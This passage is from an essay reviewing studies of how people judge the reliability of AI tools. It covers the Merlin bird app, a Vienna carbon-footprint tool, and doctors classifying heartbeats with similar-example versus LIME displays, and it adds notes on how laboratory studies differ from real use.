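When asked about trusting the app, one Merlin user praised its makers and advised anyone who wanted to learn about a bird to "Just go straight to Cornell". *eRollin’ On Green* (Cech and Wagner, 2019) describes an earlier project in Vienna in which the maker's identity seems to have mattered even more. Residents of the Aspern Seestadt area worked with a local research lab to create an online tool that showed each person's carbon footprint.

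As Atf and Lewis summarise the results, participants trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, not a company seeking profit. They appreciated the detailed explanations of its data, calculations and limitations, but these explanations had little effect on their experience of the tool or their intention to use it.

The tool calculated emissions and may not have used AI at all. The local community helped create it, so participants may have known the researchers personally, which would make the makers' identity matter more than usual. Few people can check a carbon footprint the way a birder can check a bird identification, and those who can't may reasonably ask who produced the figure. However, a maker with no reason to mislead anyone can still miscalculate.

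Bayes' rule shows why a good reputation can make the display matter less. Recall the hypothetical viewer who thought that 40 percent of reliable systems and 60 percent of unreliable ones have hard displays, and whose belief fell from 70 to about 61 percent when he saw one. If he starts out 90 percent sure because he respects the maker, the same display has a smaller effect:

(0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

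His belief falls by four points instead of nine. In most laboratory experiments, the system is anonymous or invented, so participants judge it mainly by the display and perhaps a few results. Those experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a display affects trust in a product whose maker people already know.

### Heartbeats that should have looked alike

A messy display can also lower trust for a good reason. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) reports think-aloud sessions with 11 doctors and 3 medical students. They may have had no training in AI, but unlike most of the public, they could read a heartbeat trace.

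They had to sort heartbeats into four types, one normal and three abnormal, with help from an AI system. For each new heartbeat, the system found the 50 most similar ones in its training data and predicted the most common type among them. The display showed how many of the 50 belonged to each type and overlaid a selection of their traces, which looked almost like a single line if they were alike and a tangle if they varied.

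All 14 participants said they gave the prediction less weight when the traces varied a lot. They found some variation acceptable because the heartbeat was difficult, but took other variation as a sign that the system was unreliable. Looking at one set of widely varying traces, a participant said, "I wouldn't just listen to the machine", and wanted more information.

The researchers compared this with a more common display, which gave the system's probability for its prediction and used LIME to highlight the parts of the heartbeat that had most influenced that prediction.

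| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and highlighting | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |

With the highlighting, half the participants at some point leaned towards the right answer and then persuaded themselves of the system's wrong one. One started to say that a heartbeat was abnormal, saw that the system had classified it as normal, and found reasons to agree. A questionnaire at the end would probably not have recorded this change of mind.

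Each participant saw only four wrong predictions per display. Based on the reported spreads, the 25-point drop in agreement with wrong predictions has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The wrong predictions may also have been easier to spot in one set of heartbeats than in the other. In their comments, participants described what they saw in the traces and why it made them doubt the prediction, which makes it more likely that the traces themselves helped.

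A lay viewer could see the tangle too, but probably couldn't tell whether it came from an ambiguous heartbeat or a bad model. When the supposedly similar heartbeats looked nothing like the new one, even the doctors sometimes didn't realize that the system might have had too few examples of that type to learn from.

### What a laboratory session leaves out

In 2023, Kim and colleagues wrote that surprisingly little research had examined how people trust AI systems they actually use. Most studies recruited people and gave them a hypothetical system. These participants seldom have anything to lose. Kim and colleagues argue that trust requires some risk, and that without it, participants' ratings measure confidence rather than trust.

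The researchers wanted to know whether higher stakes would change the Merlin users' decisions, so they asked the users to imagine a vet who needed to know the species of a sick bird before treating it. Some would have tried the app but checked its answer carefully. Others doubted that it could help, and one pointed out that its training data probably contained few sick birds. But one user chose the app because it would be the easiest option. Ease of use can affect whether people use a system, even if it doesn't change how accurate they think it is.

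Those decisions were still hypothetical. A bird app could test the same questions in ordinary use by showing a confidence score to a random half of its users for a season. The developers could record how often each group accepted an identification and ask experts to check a sample of the photographs. They could also occasionally ask users how well they understood the app and how reliable they thought it was, to see whether the two judgements changed together and whether either followed the app's actual accuracy.

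The developers would also have to count the people who stopped using the app. If the confidence scores drove away the users who trusted the app least, average trust among those who remained would rise, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The field study of gig drivers came closer to this than most experiments, because the drivers used the tool in their work and could eventually compare its estimates with what they earned.
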